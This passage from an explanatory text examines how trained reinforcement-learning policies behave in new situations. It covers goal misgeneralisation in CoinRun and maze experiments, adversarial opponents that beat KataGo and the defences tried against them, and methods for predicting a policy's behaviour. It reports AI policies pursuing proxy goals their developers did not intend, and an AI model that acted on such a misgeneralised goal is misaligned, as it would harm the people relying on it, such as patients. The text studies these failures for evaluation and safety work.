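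The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained policies on levels that varied in layout but always had the coin at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places. The policies still jumped and dodged well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

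Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. A policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. They distinguish it from an ordinary loss of skill, in which the policy does nothing sensible, and argue that it may be more dangerous because a capable policy can reach much worse states.

A success rate can overstate how well a policy has learned its goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* training on 100,000 levels and tested the resulting policy on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The policy got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a baseline that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained policy's small lead may come entirely from avoiding hazards. In one recorded episode, the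 trained policy jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

The policy's behaviour in the coin test fit "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" equally well. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The policy reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it was going right. The critic, however, gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, and in 950 images its estimates hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. An analyst who inferred the policy's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the policy would stop at the wall.

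### Opponents that beat KataGo

A shift is worst when someone chooses the new cases to make the policy fail. KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, combines a trained network with a search through possible continuations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents trained specifically against KataGo that won more than 97% of games. The opponents did not play Go well, but they led KataGo into serious blunders, most reliably by exploiting its misjudgement of large ring-shaped groups of stones. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

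Nobody could have predicted this from records of ordinary games. Such positions are rare in games between normal players, but an opponent who knows the weakness can aim for them in every game, which makes k very large.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the updated networks learned to beat the original opponent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others by training new opponents against each. The second defence was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table also includes a result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work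 by the research organisation FAR.AI. The amount of search is the number of steps the defender's program takes before each move, and KataGo needs only about 64 to be superhuman.

| Defence | Defender's search | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
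| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had already met, and the separately trained attacker was nearly harmless once the defender searched more deeply. But that attacker needed less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defender. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, so the defenders had learned to handle particular examples of the weakness but were still vulnerable to others. One new kind of attack led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 search steps.

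The transformer result rules out one simple explanation, that convolutional networks process the board too locally. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against itself and may never encounter play that exposes its blind spots. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixed network design meant to recognise patterns that span the whole board, which raised the win rate in full-size Go from 53.6% to 60.9%. But a higher win rate in ordinary play is little evidence of safety against a new opponent, since KataGo was already superhuman when it lost.

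These results apply most directly to systems with real opponents, such as network defence, and less directly to sepsis treatment, where the patient is not trying to defeat the policy. But a policy can also fail with a partner whose habits are unfamiliar. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a fixed policy earned a reward of 240 when it played a game with a copy of itself. The reward was only 4.6 with a partner trained to expose the policy's weaknesses without simply sabotaging the game. One weakness was that the policy moved as if every partner would pass it clockwise. A doctor who works with a decision-support system also has habits, and these may not have appeared in the policy's training.

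### Small changes with small effects

Engineers routinely extrapolate from tests and can justify it by stating what they assume about the system. One common assumption is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the situation has a small effect on the outcome.

Take a parking policy and measure its clearance, the closest it comes to another car during an episode. Suppose that changing the car's starting direction by one degree never changes the clearance by more than 0.1 metres. The analyst tests every fourth degree, so every untested direction is within two degrees of a tested one. If the smallest clearance in the tests is 0.5 metres, the clearance in any direction is at least

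0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.3 metres

The argument is sound, but it depends on the figure of 0.1. The analyst can't safely estimate that figure from the tests, because they would not show a sudden jump between two tested directions. Policies that choose between separate actions are prone to such jumps because, when two Q-values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the observation can switch the policy from a low dose to a high one.

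Lin and colleagues found isolated failures in simple control tasks, which is evidence against assuming smoothness by default. Go provides further evidence. People find the variations of the ring attack about equally easy to handle, but Tseng and colleagues report that what the defenders learned did "not appear to generalize smoothly" from one variation to another. Situations that seem similar to a person may therefore be very different for the network.

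Coverage is another problem, because closely spaced tests are impractical when an input has as many readings as a sepsis chart. A formal proof over a region of inputs avoids both problems for the network's output, but does not by itself avoid them for a whole episode.

### Known ranges of variation

The 3k/n limit requires the analyst to know how common each kind of case will be in use. A hospital can often find this out by classifying its recent patients before it installs a system, and can then draw test cases in the same proportions. This assumption is probably the easiest to check, but it needs rechecking whenever the hospital's patients or procedures change.

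Choosing which variables to compare is the difficult part. In another of the games that Langosco and colleagues used, the player collects keys and spends them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels reversed that ratio. In testing, the policy went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. An analyst comparing the kinds of objects and the layouts would have found nothing new in the test levels. Testing on other hospitals' records has the same limitation, because it covers only the ways those hospitals happen to differ.

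### Varied training

Developers can also train the policy on a wide range of situations, hoping it will handle new ones. This worked well in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the policy became much more likely to go to the coin in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a policy trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

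The variation has to be of the right kind. The original CoinRun policies had already trained on many different layouts, but this didn't help because the coin never moved. The amount of variation needed also differs between tasks. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where the cheese was originally in the top right-hand corner, the policy kept heading for that corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

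*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a little variation may not be enough. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in a proportion α of training levels, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest. Its average loss is therefore at most α. Training never finds the exact optimum, so if it stops at any policy within ε of the best possible average return, it can end with the corner policy when α is no larger than ε.

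In these experiments, agents trained on a random mix of levels learned the wrong goal unless informative levels made up at least about 10% of the total in two games and about 1% in a third. Together with the 2% in CoinRun, these figures suggest that analysts can't check a training log against one standard percentage.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the policy has the most regret, meaning the largest gap between its return and the best return possible in that level. Their guarantee is that if regret is at most ε in every level, a shift in how often those levels occur cannot raise the average regret above ε, because an average cannot exceed the maximum.

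The guarantee covers only levels that the developers' level generator can produce, and only if training finds the worst ones. When the most flexible training method was given the exact best possible return, its agents learned the right goal in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was informative. When the method had to estimate the best return from experience, its agents did worse than those from plain random training in the game with keys and chests. An analyst can also search for high-regret levels after training, but the true worst case may have higher regret than any level the search finds.

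Armstrong and colleagues tried a different approach in CoinRun, using a proprietary algorithm. From 50 levels with moved coins and no reward information, the algorithm produced two possible goals: reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. After a person chose the coin, further training raised the success rate from 59.13% to 71.70%. A version that pursued both goals, without a person choosing between them, reached 65.42%. The approach requires examples of the new situation, so it can't help with changes that nobody anticipates.

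### An understood mechanism

An analyst who knows how a policy makes its decisions can work out what it will do in a new situation. For example, an analyst who knows that a CoinRun policy goes right can correctly predict that it will run past a coin in the middle of a level and through a permeable wall. Successful episodes from the training levels would not support either prediction, however many there were.

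A readable policy makes it easier to predict how a system will behave in untested situations. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision tree trained directly by reinforcement learning in a small grid where the goal was always in the top right-hand corner and the lava never moved. A reader could tell from the tree's rules that it had learned to solve that one layout but not to look for the goal, before anyone built a new level to demonstrate the failure.

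An analyst usually has a hypothesis about how a neural network works, rather than its actual rules, and the hypothesis may hold only in the situations that suggested it. It gains support when it correctly predicts something that rival explanations do not, as with the permeable wall. General beliefs about what networks prefer are a poor substitute for such predictions. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports later maze experiments in which shape usually mattered more than colour.

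### Comparing predictions with results

Brown and Young then made quantitative predictions and tested them. They trained 298 policies to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring in small mazes. Some policies had one stage of training, and others had two with a different goal in each. They put each policy in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. The objects included a colour and two shapes that had never been a training goal. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded which object the policy reached first, if any.

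They first checked whether a policy's choices were consistent enough to predict. They fitted a score for each object to a policy's choices on three quarters of the object pairs, then used the scores to predict its choices on the rest. The scores correctly identified the object that the policy would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This is encouraging for an analyst who can run some tests in the new kind of situation, since those tests largely predict the others. But all of these choices were made in unfamiliar mazes, so the result doesn't show that choices in the training mazes predict choices in unfamiliar ones.

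The second prediction used only a description of the training. In Brown and Young's model, every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the two. The probability that the policy reaches object a before object b is

exp(vₐ) / (1 + exp(vₐ) + exp(v_b))

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training on a goal raises that goal's value to a fixed level, and other objects gain or lose value according to their similarity to it. The model estimates these similarities from the data, with 57 adjustable numbers shared by all the policies. For a policy trained only on red crosses, the fitted numbers give a value of 0.73 to a black cross and −1.34 to a red ring. The model therefore predicts that the policy will reach the cross first in 62% of mazes, the ring in 8%, and neither in 30%.

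Across all policies and objects, the model's values had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the scores fitted to actual behaviour and accounted for about two thirds of their variation. A version fitted only to policies trained in one stage also successfully predicted the preferences of policies trained in two, which is a harder test than predicting more policies of the same type.

The results also show that goals from the first stage of training still influenced behaviour after the second, even when the second goal differed in both colour and shape. A model based only on the last stage made worse predictions. A developer who gives an analyst only the log of the final training run is therefore withholding evidence about how the policy will behave in new situations.

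This is still far from predicting how a treatment policy will behave in a new hospital. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one simple kind of maze, and they trained each policy only once. They could also list in advance every feature that mattered. Their model predicts which object a policy will prefer, whereas a hospital needs to know how often the policy will cause harm. Failure predictors come closer to answering that question, but DreamTest was worse at distinguishing failures from passes on all five of its shifted sets. To build a similar model for sepsis, developers would have to train many policies in different ways, decide which patient features to vary, and have a simulator they trusted for the new conditions.
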